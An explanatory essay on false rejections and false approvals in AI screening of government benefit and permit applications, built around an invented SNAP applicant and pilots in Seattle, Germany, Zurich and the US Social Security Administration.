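# Wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals in AI screening of applications to government

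## The two errors in screening an application

People apply to government offices for food benefits, unemployment pay, health coverage, building permits and many other things that the law grants only to those who meet its conditions. The office must screen each application by checking that it is complete and then that the applicant qualifies. In screening, the office can wrongly reject a person who qualifies or approve one who doesn't.

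Caseworkers made both errors long before computers, and software now does part of the screening. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes New Hampshire officials working with Google's Gemini on how people submit unemployment claims, and a Florida budget that includes an AI system to check eligibility for food benefits. News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's health department has begun using AI so that it can review more food-benefit cases.

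The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the main food benefit in the United States, and the states run it under federal rules. It is a good worked example because those rules spell out most of the stages and researchers have studied its denials closely.

### From submission to payment or closure

Teresa Boyd, an invented applicant, works irregular shifts in a warehouse and has two children. Her pay is low enough that she qualifies, but neither she nor the office knows that for certain.

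Boyd applies online on March 1. *Scheduling the Interview*, guidance from the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, requires only a name, an address and a signature for a valid application. The state has 30 days from the filing date to give an eligible household the chance to participate, or 7 days if the household meets the criteria for expedited service. Boyd's household does not meet them.

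Next, a clerk or a program does the completeness check, which establishes whether the application contains every required answer and document, before anyone decides eligibility. The office requires a month of payslips. Boyd gets one every two weeks and has uploaded only one of the two, so the check marks the second as missing.

The office then triages its applications, sorting them into routes such as fast approval, ordinary review or investigation. Some offices do this earlier or more than once. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Nevada has bought software that scores potential errors by risk, so that caseworkers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Boyd's case goes to ordinary review. A caseworker interviews her by phone, because the state must interview every household that files a valid application.

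The payslip is still missing, so the office has to ask for it. USDA's *State Agency Requirements for Required and Missing Verification for Regular Initial Applications* (2017) describes two duties. When a household applies, the state must send a notice explaining what kinds of proof it accepts. If something is still missing later, the state must request that item, even if the first notice was already specific, allow at least 10 days for it, and offer help getting it. The office sends Boyd its request on March 10. The payslip is on her employer's payroll website, and she has lost the password.

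If Boyd sends the payslip, a caseworker compares her income with the limit and the state either pays or refuses. If she hasn't sent it by day 30, the office lacks the income information it needs to decide. When the household caused the delay, the state may deny the application that day or keep it pending. After a denial, the state must reopen the case if the payslip arrives within the next 30 days, though Boyd loses her benefits for March.

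If Boyd never sends it and the case stays closed, she has received a procedural denial, meaning a refusal because a step was not completed, with no finding that she is ineligible.

### False rejection, false acceptance and the trouble with "false positive"

A false rejection occurs when an eligible person does not receive a benefit or permit because the office refuses or closes the application, as happened to Boyd. A false acceptance occurs when the office approves an application from someone who does not qualify. For example, Boyd's neighbor might have a second job that takes her over the income limit, but the office approves her anyway. She may have lied, but she may also have misread the form, or the caseworker may have added up her wages wrongly.

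Neither definition depends on whether the office followed its own rules. FRAC (2026), a US anti-hunger group, gives the example of an applicant who cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview. The state classifies the case as properly denied because the applicant did not complete the interview. If the household was eligible, the denial is still a false rejection.

Economists classify these errors slightly differently. In *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take Up of Social Benefits*, Kleven and Kopczuk (2008) distinguish eligible people who never apply (type Ia errors), eligible applicants who are rejected (type Ib) and ineligible applicants who are accepted (type II). Type Ib corresponds to false rejection and type II to false acceptance. Kleven and Kopczuk cite an estimate for US disability benefits that puts the award error rate at about 20 percent and the rejection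 error rate at about 60 percent.

"False positive" is a worse term for these errors because its meaning depends on what the system is looking for. If software searches for eligible people, a false positive is a false acceptance. If it searches for problems, a false positive is a flag on a case with nothing wrong in it, which can lead to a false rejection. The terms "type I" and "type II" don't help much either. Kleven and Kopczuk call their type I error a false negative, while statistics textbooks normally use type I for a false positive.

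Michigan has had systems that look for problems in two programs. MiDAS, which looked for unemployment fraud, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, Blake writes, and when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93 percent involved no fraud. Those were false positives, meaning that the system found fraud where there was none, not that it paid the wrong people. The state's newer SNAP tool, MiCARA, looks for possible errors before a caseworker approves a case. Officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. An eligibility specialist still makes the decision, so a wrong flag doesn't by itself reject an applicant, but it can mean the applicant has to answer another question.

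### An incomplete file and an ineligible person

A completeness check can make two errors. It can mark a complete application as missing something (a false deficiency flag) or pass an incomplete one (a missed gap).

These errors don't correspond to false rejection and false acceptance. Boyd was eligible even though her file was incomplete, while her neighbor could send in every document on the list and still earn too much. A completeness check can therefore be right about every file and still cause false rejections. In Boyd's case, the check correctly found that the second payslip was missing, the office asked for it, she never sent it, and an eligible family went without. If the check had missed the gap, the caseworker might have correctly approved her based on the first payslip.

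Denial records do not show how often an incomplete file belongs to an eligible person, because a procedural denial means that the office never determined eligibility. Procedural denials are common, though. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, which uses one mountain-plains state's records for 2011 to 2022, found that the state denied 63 percent of new applicants and that 56 percent of those denials were procedural, so about 35 of every 100 applicants were denied on procedural grounds. In Los Angeles, missed interviews alone ended 33.7 percent of applications, against 6.5 percent for ineligibility, according to figures in NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*.

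Some of these people did qualify. Moynihan, in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, reports that many people whom Los Angeles County had first denied applied again and were approved. The same is probably true of some people already on the program, who must periodically prove they are still eligible. In the mountain-plains records, 39 percent of participants with no earnings lost their benefits at that point, and 82 percent of those denials were procedural. A household with no earnings can have other income, but it is likely to be eligible.

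Reducing denials for incomplete information may not raise enrollment much. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government team that tests changes to public programs, studied 33,574 people who applied for SNAP online in a large southern state in late 2023. All of them were due to get text messages reminding them to send their documents, and a randomly chosen half also got a link to a simpler upload page that needed no password. In the group without the link, caseworkers denied 21.1 percent of applicants for incomplete information. The link cut that rate by 1.1 percentage points, but enrollment was 43.3 percent without the link and 43.8 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

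The team suggests that some of the people the easier page helped sent in their papers only to learn that they were ineligible. Consistent with this, slightly more people in the group with the link were found ineligible, but that difference could also have been due to chance. Most applicants also received only two of the seven planned messages. The trial therefore doesn't show that most people with incomplete files are ineligible, but it is evidence against assuming that every procedural denial is a false rejection.

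### A thousand applications

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications, 600 from eligible people and 400 from ineligible people. No real office would know these two numbers.

| | Office approves | Office refuses or closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant is eligible** | 510 (correct) | 90 (false rejection) | 600 |
| **Applicant is ineligible** | 30 (false acceptance) | 370 (correct) | 400 |
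| **Total** | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is 90 out of 600 eligible applicants, or 15 percent. The false acceptance rate is 30 out of 540 approved applicants, or about 5.6 percent. The rates deliberately use different bases, because the first measures a qualified applicant's risk of being rejected and the second measures the share of approvals that are wrong. The choice of base greatly changes the percentage, since the same 90 people are 15 percent of eligible applicants, nearly 20 percent of those refused and 9 percent of all applicants.

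Suppose 60 of the 90 were like Boyd, with a real gap in the file that they never filled. Another 12 had sent everything, received a false deficiency flag and gave up. For the last 18, the caseworker had all the documents but miscalculated the income. If the completeness check never made an error, the office would save at most 12 of the 90.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 880 out of 1,000, or 88 percent. Suppose the office starts accepting one payslip instead of two. False rejections fall from 90 to 30, but some people over the income limit now get through, and false acceptances rise from 30 to 90. A vendor could truthfully advertise either version as 88 percent accurate, even though the false rejection rate has dropped from 15 percent to 5 percent and the false acceptance rate among approved applicants has risen from 5.6 percent to 13.6 percent (90 out of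 660). Which version is better depends on how much harm each error does, and the office should set its approval threshold accordingly.

The table also leaves out everyone who never applied. If 150 eligible people never applied, the eligible population is 750. Take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, is then 510 out of 750, or 68 percent, under the strict rules and 76 percent under the looser ones. Kleven and Kopczuk note that in real survey data it is hard to separate eligible people who never applied from those the office rejected, because a survey shows only that an eligible person does not have the benefit.

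The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that 88 percent of eligible households participated in SNAP in fiscal year 2022. This is compatible with a 63 percent denial rate because the denial rate comes from one state, many of the people that state denied were ineligible, and a household denied in March can apply again in May and count as a participant. Take-up can therefore be high even when there are many false rejections that last for months.

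### Administrative burden

A lost password stopped Boyd, though it was minor compared with the months of groceries at stake. Researchers call such obstacles administrative burden, meaning the time, effort, money and stress involved in dealing with a public office. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into three kinds of cost.

- **Learning costs** come from finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. In surveys that they cite, about half of the eligible people who were not receiving SNAP believed that they were ineligible.
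- **Compliance costs** come from filling in forms, supplying proof and renewing on time. Boyd's payslip belongs here.
- **Psychological costs** include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. In one survey of people who were probably eligible for food stamps but not receiving them, 27 percent said that they would not apply. Many of them disliked the idea of depending on handouts or didn't want others to see them shopping with the stamps.

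On this account, a burden is what a person experiences because of a rule, not the rule itself. A salaried worker with a tidy inbox can meet the rule "Send two payslips" in about a minute, but Boyd lost the whole benefit because of it. Moynihan and colleagues also use behavioral economics to explain why a demand that seems minor to the official who designed it can have dramatic effects. People tend to put off an unpleasant task even when doing it today would bring them much more later.

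Still, many burdens serve legitimate purposes, according to the same article. In the estimates it collects, programs that cover nearly everyone, such as Social Security and Medicare, had take-up near 100 percent, while SNAP at that time reached about two-thirds of eligible people. But a program for people with low incomes has to determine who has a low income, and the obvious way is to ask for proof.

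Kleven and Kopczuk put this in a simple model. The office sees only a noisy measurement of an applicant's earning ability, *a* + *ε*/*α*, where *a* is the true ability, *ε* is random error and *α* is the rigor of the screening. It approves anyone whose measurement falls below a cutoff. One can think of more rigor as more tests (interviews, documents, medical opinions) whose results the office averages. As *α* rises, the noise shrinks, so an eligible person who applies is more likely to be approved. But more rigor also takes more of every applicant's time and effort, and some eligible people will decide that applying isn't worth it. In the model, people make that choice once, before they apply, but Boyd gave up halfway, so her case appears in the state's records as a denial.

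The noise also differs from person to person. Kleven and Kopczuk allow for two equally eligible people to face different amounts of it, because one has a language barrier, doesn't know the procedures or can't understand the formal requirements. At the same level of rigor and the same cutoff, that person is more likely to be wrongly rejected.

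## How an AI completeness check works and where it fails

The Senatsverwaltung für Stadtentwicklung, Bauen und Wohnen reports in *Nachfragen zur Situation in den bezirklichen Wohnungsämtern* (2025) that checking documents and asking for missing ones takes up much of the time that a housing-benefit application takes in Berlin. The department was preparing to test an AI completeness check in four districts but couldn't yet estimate how much time it would save. Maryland has hired the AI developer Anthropic to help caseworkers verify documents in a program whose staff process more than 150,000 of them a month by hand, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026).

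Most of these products work in roughly the same way. For example, forml, which Frankfurt and Düsseldorf tried on applications for subsidized-housing certificates, splits the uploads into documents, classifies each one, extracts its data, checks whether everything is there, and helps staff request anything missing. The two cities took part in a German federal trial of nine AI products between March and May 2026. *Deutschland kann KI*, a report by the federal digital ministry (BMDS), describes the trial.

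### From uploaded pages to a list of gaps

People often send several documents in one file, so the program first has to work out where each document ends. Suppose Teresa Boyd had uploaded both of her payslips as consecutive pages of one PDF. If the program treated them as a single two-page payslip, it would mark the second as missing, which is a false deficiency flag. If she had sent only one payslip that ran to two pages, the program might count it as two, which would be a missed gap.

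In *Khondo* (2026), Azad, Ahmed and colleagues tested this step on 1,050 packets they assembled from Bangladeshi government forms, some with their pages shuffled. They used five general-purpose AI models without training them for the task. The models were fairly good at grouping pages that belonged together, but much worse at putting shuffled pages back in order. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what random ordering would achieve, the best model scored 0.82 and the weakest 0.05. The models also ordered English pages more reliably than Bangla ones, so the language of an applicant's documents can affect how often the program makes a mistake. These packets were artificial, as were the English ones in *Splitting Documents at Lower Cost* (2026), and photos that applicants take at home are probably harder to sort.

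Next, the program labels each document as a payslip, a lease, a bank statement and so on. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes software that classifies scanned images and sends them to the right area for processing. If a program labels Boyd's second payslip a bank statement, it reports a payslip missing. If it labels a bank statement a payslip, it can report that she has met the requirement when she hasn't. The Khondo tests included a related task, assigning each page to one of 14 areas of government. The five models got only 32 to 58 percent of pages right, even when the pages were in order and all came from one area.

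Applicants mislabel documents too. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for a Portuguese program that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements. It checked about 80,000 claims with an average of eleven documents each, and applicants had put some of those documents in the wrong category. A program that looks for a payslip only among files labeled "payslip" will report it as missing if the applicant submitted it under another label.

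The program then extracts fields such as the name, the pay period and the amount. The Portuguese system used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions to return "None" for any value missing from the document. But a program may also fail to find a value because the photo is too blurry. If the office treats both cases as gaps, it will ask people for information they have already sent. Marques and colleagues report that blurry scans hurt performance, and that about 10 percent of the documents were in file formats their system didn't support. The system flagged those files for reviewers to check by hand, which is much better than counting them as missing. Extraction can also hide a gap. If the program misreads the date on an old payslip, the office may believe it has proof of a full month's income when it has proof of only half.

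Finally, the program compares what it has found with what the office requires, so somebody has to write down exactly which applicants need which documents. Seattle found that difficult when it tested CivCheck, a program that screens building-permit applications. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, CivCheck flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey. It had applied the written rule correctly, since projects like these typically need a survey, but the flags were false because city staff had used their discretion to waive the requirement in all four cases. One site had steep slopes, but the work was entirely inside an existing basement.

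Matching also compares documents with each other, and harmless differences can produce flags. Marques and colleagues provide a sample report that calls for a manual check because one document gives a different door number from the other two. The difference might matter, or it might be a typo. Axios notes that slightly different income figures on applications for different aid programs can deprive people of benefits they qualify for.

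A completeness check can miss a gap because its rule is too narrow, but many missed gaps come from what the applicant left out. If Boyd's neighbor doesn't mention her second job, the program won't check for payslips from it, and her file will pass as complete. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) builds this limit into a simulation of AI review of SNAP cases. The simulated software flags 80 percent of the errors that it could detect from the file and none of the income that leaves no trace there. The 80 percent is an assumption, but better document reading won't find income that the file doesn't show.

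### From the notice to the closed file

A false flag does not harm the applicant as long as it stays on the office's computer. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, one flag in five is false, but an experienced reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and dismisses it if there is no error. Marques and colleagues count false alerts among the "minor" errors because a reviewer can recognize them immediately. A false alert would not be minor if the program sent the applicant a letter before a reviewer had checked the alert.

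The deficiency notice, the letter that tells an applicant what is missing, can create new errors. If the office uses a template that lists every document it might need, it will ask people to resend documents it already has. If the notice omits a missing item, the applicant can send everything listed and still have an incomplete file.

The wording of the letter also affects whether an applicant can spot a mistake. Suppose Boyd did send both payslips and gets a letter that reads "Proof of income incomplete." She might send the same two pages again, look for some other document, or conclude that she earns too much. A better letter would read, "We have your payslip dated February 13. We could not find the one dated February 27. If you already sent it, call this number." She can see from this that the office has lost track of a page. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How to Streamline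 Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP* lists three ways eligible people can miss out on benefits: the notice never reaches them, they don't understand what to do, or the agency mishandles the documents they send.

German law lets an office refuse a benefit for lack of cooperation only after it has warned the person in writing and set a reasonable deadline. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, reproduces this provision in its guidance. Jobcenter Köln (2024) tells its staff that they can't refuse if the letter never arrived. The DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, summarizes a ruling against an office that had reduced a woman's benefit. She had failed to cooperate, but the reduction was unlawful because the written warning had not been specific enough about the consequences.

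The deadline starts when the notice goes out. The state could not deny Boyd until 30 days after she applied, but when USDA's Food and Nutrition Service reviewed a waiver that allowed earlier denials, 24 states were using it.

States also differ in how much time they leave for correcting a mistake. Suppose an office sends Boyd a mistaken request on March 10, nine days after she applied. Illinois Department of Human Services' *Verification Requested But Not Provided* instructs caseworkers to deny the application as soon as possible once the applicant has had a written request, 10 days to respond and an offer of help. Boyd could therefore be denied around March 20. In North Carolina, the state health department (NCDHHS) requires caseworkers to ask twice for required proof before denying the application on day 30. Boyd would get a second letter and have until March 31 to resolve the mistake.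 The same false flag is therefore much more likely to become a false rejection in Illinois.

In *Versagung von Leistungen bei Verletzung der Mitwirkungspflichten* (2023), the German social court SG Augsburg held that a two-week deadline can be reasonable even when the office asks for a larger number of documents. The court also held that a refusal caused by the parents' failure to cooperate applies to their young children.

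More false flags can arise during the time allowed for a reply. An applicant may answer on time, but the reply may sit unopened in a queue or end up in someone else's file. The program then finds no new document and records that nothing arrived. It can also make the opposite error if it counts any upload as an answer, because a photo of the wrong page then clears the request.

Offices also lose documents without AI, and the mistake can be hard to put right, as a German case in the legal database Omnilex (2018) shows. A self-employed man was receiving benefits provisionally, and the job center asked him for his final income papers by May 31, 2017. It found none and demanded €3,581.69 back. He replied that he had handed the papers in personally on May 4, and he submitted them again. The job center searched, found nothing and rejected his objection because the papers had not arrived by the deadline.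 An automatic receipt naming each document the office received would help people in this position, whether a clerk or a program lost the page.

A false flag does much less harm if the applicant can still correct the file after a denial. SNAP allows time for this, as Boyd's case showed, but people have to know about it. Under the rules in the Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Model Notice Toolkit*, a denial notice for an unfinished application must explain how the household can reopen the case without a new application, and by when. In Germany, an office may pay the benefit retroactively if the person supplies what was missing and qualifies. In *Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende*, a Munich court (LSG München, 2023) held that the refusal itself must make clear that it lasts only until the person supplies what was missing. In a case from Omnilex (2023), a job center misstated the law by telling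 people that it would ignore documents sent after the deadline, so anyone who believed it would have had no reason to send them.

### Why longer files attract more false flags

Suppose a program checks each required item correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors on different items are independent. It passes a complete file only if it gets every item right. For a complete file with 4 items, the chance of that is 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent, so the program wrongly flags about 8 percent of such files. With 12 items, the chance is 0.98¹², or about 78 percent, so it wrongly flags about 22 percent. In general, if *p* is the accuracy per item and *n* is the number of items, the program wrongly flags a share of 1 − *pⁿ* of complete files.

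Boyd's file might contain four items: an identity card, proof of rent and two payslips. Imagine another applicant, Marcus Hale, who has two part-time jobs, repairs bicycles on weekends and shares custody of his daughter. The office asks him for 12 items: his identity card, proof of rent, four weekly payslips from one job, two payslips from the other, a ledger, receipts and a bank statement for the repair business, and the custody agreement. Hale may be poorer than Boyd, but he is nearly three times as likely to get a false flag because he has to submit more documents. People with several jobs need payslips from each one, self-employed people have no employer to document their earnings, and separated parents may have to prove where a child lives.

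The Canton of Zurich's *AI for building permits* asks whether it is enough for an AI check to be right 95 percent of the time, or whether it needs to reach 99 percent. If those figures refer to single items, the answer depends heavily on how many items the file contains.

| Accuracy per item | Complete 4-item files wrongly flagged | Complete 12-item files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 46% |
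| 98% | 8% | 22% |
| 99% | 4% | 11% |

To wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of complete 12-item files, the program would need to judge each item correctly about 99.6 percent of the time.

Missed gaps don't build up in the same way. Suppose exactly one of Hale's 12 items is missing. The program passes his file as complete only if it makes an error on that item and none on the other 11, which has a probability of about 1.6 percent. So a program that is equally accurate on present and missing items will wrongly flag 22 percent of complete 12-item files but pass fewer than 2 percent of files missing one item. An office that checks only whether incomplete files get through would think the program was working very well.

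Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a phone with a scratched lens blurs every page. In the extreme case, where the program gets either every item in a file right or every item wrong, it flags only 2 percent of complete files, however long they are. That is much lower than the total with independent errors, but the affected applicants would get flags on everything they sent, and new photos from the same phone wouldn't help.

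An office can also shorten the list of required documents. If it can confirm Hale's wages from data it already has, he no longer has to submit his six payslips, and his risk of a false flag falls from 22 to about 11 percent without improving the software.

### What the tests measured

The German federal trial comes closest to these conditions, because some of its pilots handled real applications for social benefits. Kreis Borken, a district in western Germany, used a program built on software from the company deepset to process applications for help with the cost of care. The program was 76.7 percent accurate at splitting, naming and classifying the documents, and 60 percent accurate at the asset check, which extracts financial data to assess what the applicant owns. The target was above 90 percent. BMDS attributes the shortfall to the volume of data and the short pilot. A 75-page application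 came to about 1.3 million tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes, and cost about a dollar to run.

Neither of Borken's figures separates false deficiency flags from missed gaps. A misclassified bank statement could cause a false flag, a missed gap, or neither if the office didn't need the statement. The report also doesn't define what counts as one correct result. If 76.7 percent is the chance of sorting a document correctly, and errors are independent, about two-thirds of files with four documents would contain at least one error. Staff made the final decision in every pilot, so they could have caught these errors before anyone was affected. Even at this accuracy, total processing time in Borken fell by 20 percent.

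The trial's most striking result came from myo formfix, which guides people through the same kind of care application and organizes their documents for the office. The time from application to decision fell from 85 to 47 days, and the work on each file from 260 to 180 minutes. BMDS gives exactly these figures for all the sites, which included Cologne and two Berlin districts. Every office is unlikely to have had identical results, so the numbers are probably averages or estimates. They also don't measure errors. Files may have moved faster because applicants sent better documents, but they would also move faster if the program passed incomplete files. Frankfurt and Düsseldorf tested forml only on synthetic data and did not measure its effects.

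Seattle did count the two errors separately. CivCheck's staff ran 29 past permit applications through 34 completeness checks, and the city compared the results with what its own reviewers had found. The reviewers had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting the applications, but 35 of those concerned things the checks didn't cover. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55 and missed 7. It also produced the four false flags about topographic surveys.

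The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a summary for the public, gives the result as "87% accurate." That figure is the share of covered problems that CivCheck found, 48 out of 55. It doesn't account for false flags, so it would be the same no matter how many CivCheck produced. CivCheck found 53 percent of all 90 problems. The test also couldn't detect gaps that both CivCheck and the reviewers missed, and it included only 29 applications, so a few different cases could have changed the results noticeably.

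In a second Seattle test, CivCheck assessed whether building designs in 57 applications complied with the code. It agreed with the reviewers' final decisions in 91.7 percent of 1,262 individual checks. In 6.4 percent, it passed something that needed correction, and in 1.9 percent, it flagged something that the reviewers approved. (The city, like Marques and colleagues, calls the first type of error a false positive because it treats a pass as a "positive.") There were about 22 checks per application, so if the unnecessary flags fell at random, about a third of the applications had at least one.

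Marques and colleagues also define the two errors separately. They tested their system on about 7,000 fields from 200 claims and found that 88 percent of the outputs were accurate and most of the errors were minor. They prioritized reducing false flags because these create extra work for reviewers. After the system went live, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent, while requests for clarification barely changed, from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. There was no control group, so something else may have reduced the appeals. The nearly unchanged rate of clarification requests suggests that the system didn't send applicants many more of them.

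Zurich's project team ran 3,336 tests by asking eight AI models the same questions about building plans three times each, which works out at 139 questions. The plans came from a small number of real applications. Another AI model then scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. The models were good at extracting labeled information and recognizing the type of plan, but unreliable at measuring distances and counting windows. The scores can't separate the two errors, since a model might lose points for overlooking something on the plan or for reporting something that wasn't there. The team concluded that AI can help with well-defined parts of the review but can't reliably check a whole application in one step.

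These permit studies show that software can apply a long list of document requirements but struggles where staff use discretion, and that unclear rules cause errors however well the software reads. A benefits office should expect the same problems, for example when a caseworker would accept an employer's letter in place of a payslip.

But a benefits office can't use them to predict how often the software will misread a photo of a crumpled payslip, because architects submit drawings. They also don't show what happens to benefits applicants after a false flag. Seattle interviewed 20 people about CivCheck, 12 of them architects, developers or designers, and the builders in the group handled about 12 to 120 projects a year. These applicants know whom to call at the city, and a typical application goes through two or three rounds of intake corrections anyway. A false flag takes up some of their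 time, but Boyd could lose her grocery money over one, and some people in her position never answer the request.

### Checking before submission or after

Seattle plans to have applicants run CivCheck themselves before they submit. The Canton of Zurich built a similar prototype for solar panels, heat pumps and charging stations, and its program manager argues that AI can currently help most by improving applications before submission. Services Australia already has a simple version in its upload tool, which checks whether pages are missing or need rotating. After seeing what people had uploaded, Marques and colleagues recommended checking files at submission.

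The main advantage of checking before submission is that the applicant still has the document to hand. If the program can't read Boyd's payslip, she can take another photo in less than a minute. If it reports the payslip missing when it is on the screen, she can see that the program is wrong. If the program flags a problem after she submits, she learns of it days later from a letter with a deadline, and she may not remember which pages she sent.

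In Seattle, the median application took 54.5 days to pass the intake stage. The city estimated that checking applications early would cut this to 29 days with the pilot's 34 checks, and to 8 days if the software could do every intake check. Both estimates assume that applicants fix everything the program flags. The estimates differ so much because each round of review takes about a month, and an applicant avoids a round only by fixing every problem that would have caused it. If the program finds four problems out of five, the city still sends the application back for the fifth.

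A missed gap is frustrating at this stage because the applicant thinks everything is in order. City staff worried that applicants would think a pass from CivCheck meant they had met the whole building code. In Switzerland, a voluntary check could make the authority liable if it seems binding, so the Canton of Zurich advises authorities to make clear that the real review comes later.

The greater danger is a check that won't let people submit until they pass. One architect told the City of Seattle that their one worry was whether applicants with unusual projects could reach someone to overrule the software. Others wanted to bypass a flag by adding a note for the reviewer, and nearly all interviewees preferred the tool to be optional. Being blocked matters even more for benefits, because SNAP's 30-day clock starts on the filing date and Boyd can file without payslips. If a pre-check blocked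 her over a payslip on March 1 and she didn't get past it until March 12, she would lose 11 days. If she gave up, the office's records would show neither an application nor a denial.

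## How triage decides who is approved quickly and who waits

Triage determines how closely an office examines each application. Some systems, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check and several UK benefit models, flag cases for investigation, while others flag cases for quick approval.

An office can base triage on fixed rules, such as approving any household whose reported wages match its employers' tax filings, or on a score that software calculates from past cases. Canada's immigration department based its visitor-visa triage on both expert rules and past cases, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government documents. The department's Beijing office wrote one set of rules using statistics and industry trends. Software then searched past applications from China for combinations of characteristics that had consistently led to the same decision,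 and turned these into more rules. The lowest-risk applications qualified for automatic approval, and officers reviewed the medium- and high-risk ones.

### How staffing sets the cut-off

Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week, and its software scores each one from 0 to 100 for how likely the applicant is to qualify. The office's caseworkers can review 290 applications a week, and its investigators can take on 10. So the office sends the 10 lowest-scoring applications to investigation, the next 290 to ordinary review and the top 700 to fast approval. The cut-off for fast approval is therefore the 700th-highest score, say 88.

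Then three caseworkers leave, and the other seven can review only 203 applications a week. The office could lower the cut-off to, say, 84, so that 787 applications a week get fast approval. That would probably let through more people who don't qualify, and nobody has checked whether 84 is safe. Or the office could keep the cut-off at 88 and let 87 more applications pile up every week. If there is no backlog at the start, 1,305 applications will be waiting after 15 weeks, which is 45 days of work.

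Teresa Boyd, the warehouse worker, has a score of 86. With the same application, she would get her benefits right away under the lower cut-off but wait a month and a half under the higher one.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a target for the share of disability claims it flags for quick handling. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, report that the target rose from 3.8 percent in fiscal year 2009 to 6.5 percent in 2015. SSA raised it gradually as it found that it could speed up more claims without making its decisions less accurate. An office that lowers its cut-off only because staff have left has no evidence that its decisions will stay as accurate.

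### A shorter average and a longer wait

Suppose every applicant waits 20 days before an office introduces triage. Afterwards, 70 percent don't wait at all and 30 percent wait 45 days. The average wait falls by about a third, to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 days, but the slow group waits 25 days longer than before. The median, which is the wait of the person in the middle, falls from 20 days to zero, so an office that published only the median would hide the slow group's longer wait.

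When software takes over most of the files, applicants who still need a caseworker should wait less if the office keeps all its caseworkers. They wait longer if the office cuts staff by more than the work has fallen. An office can easily do this by accident, because the files that software can approve are mostly the ones that took caseworkers the least time. If software takes 70 percent of the files but only 40 percent of the work, and the office cuts 70 percent of its caseworkers, it has half as many as it needs.

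Delay can harm an eligible person even if the office never refuses them. If Boyd is approved on day 45, her case counts as a correct decision, though she has gone more than six weeks without help buying food. A long wait can also lead to a false rejection, because payslips go out of date and people move and miss letters. In extreme cases, the applicant dies before getting a decision. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that injured US veterans waited five to seven years on average for a decision on a disability appeal, and that about 7 percent died while waiting.

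An office can find out whether triage has made anyone worse off by running the triage software on last year's applications, seeing which would have gone to the slow route, and comparing how long those applicants waited with how long similar applicants wait now.

### Why some people land in the slow group

*När välfärden blir digital* (2026), a research summary from Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, reports that agencies mainly use automation to decide cases in which the applicant meets every condition, and staff handle the rest. People in complicated situations are therefore more likely to have their cases handled by staff. For example, their information may be incomplete, their circumstances may change while the case is open, several agencies may be involved, or someone may have to interpret the rules. These applicants may wait longer and find it harder to understand what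 is happening. The uncertainty leads some of them to phone or visit the office repeatedly, which also takes up staff time.

Marcus Hale, for example, has two part-time jobs, repairs bicycles and shares custody of his daughter. His employers report his wages, but nobody reports his repair income until he files a tax return, and no database may show where his daughter sleeps. Government databases mostly contain what some institution had a reason to record. *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) points out that governments didn't create these databases to deliver benefits, so the information is often a poor fit for that purpose.

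Thin records also make it harder to get a good score. Suppose 3,000 past applicants had the same profile as Boyd, 12 had the same profile as Hale, and all of them qualified. The office can be 95 percent confident that at least 99.9 percent of people with Boyd's profile qualify. With the same confidence, it can conclude only that at least 78 percent of people with Hale's profile do. If fast approval requires 99 percent, Boyd gets it and Hale doesn't, even though the office has never found anyone like him ineligible.

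Past approvals can have a similar effect. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), Canada's immigration department (IRCC) gives an example of a simple visa application: one from a person whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past 10 years. A first-time visitor can't have that record, even if the trip is genuine.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

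Some offices limit the harm through approve-only automation, in which software may approve an application but only a person may refuse it. Programs in the United States, Canada and Norway use versions of this design, though they differ in how much the software decides.

SSA's Quick Disability Determinations program screens each new disability claim with a predictive model, which determines which claims are handled first but not which are approved. According to SSA's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), the model flags a claim if the person is very likely to be disabled and the evidence should be quick to obtain. The state agency then assigns the claim within one working day to an experienced examiner, who applies the same standards as in any other case. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Quick disability determination process* (2023), requires this examiner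 to make the decision, after consulting a medical or psychological expert where necessary.

Koudou and Dely found that SSA flagged 7.1 percent of claims in fiscal year 2020. Flagged claims took 27 days on average, and the others took 113. The flag can't explain the whole difference, because the model selects claims whose evidence is easy to get, and many of those would have been quicker anyway. But the program does reach people who are close to death. Among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1 percent of those whose claims were flagged died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 percent of the rest.

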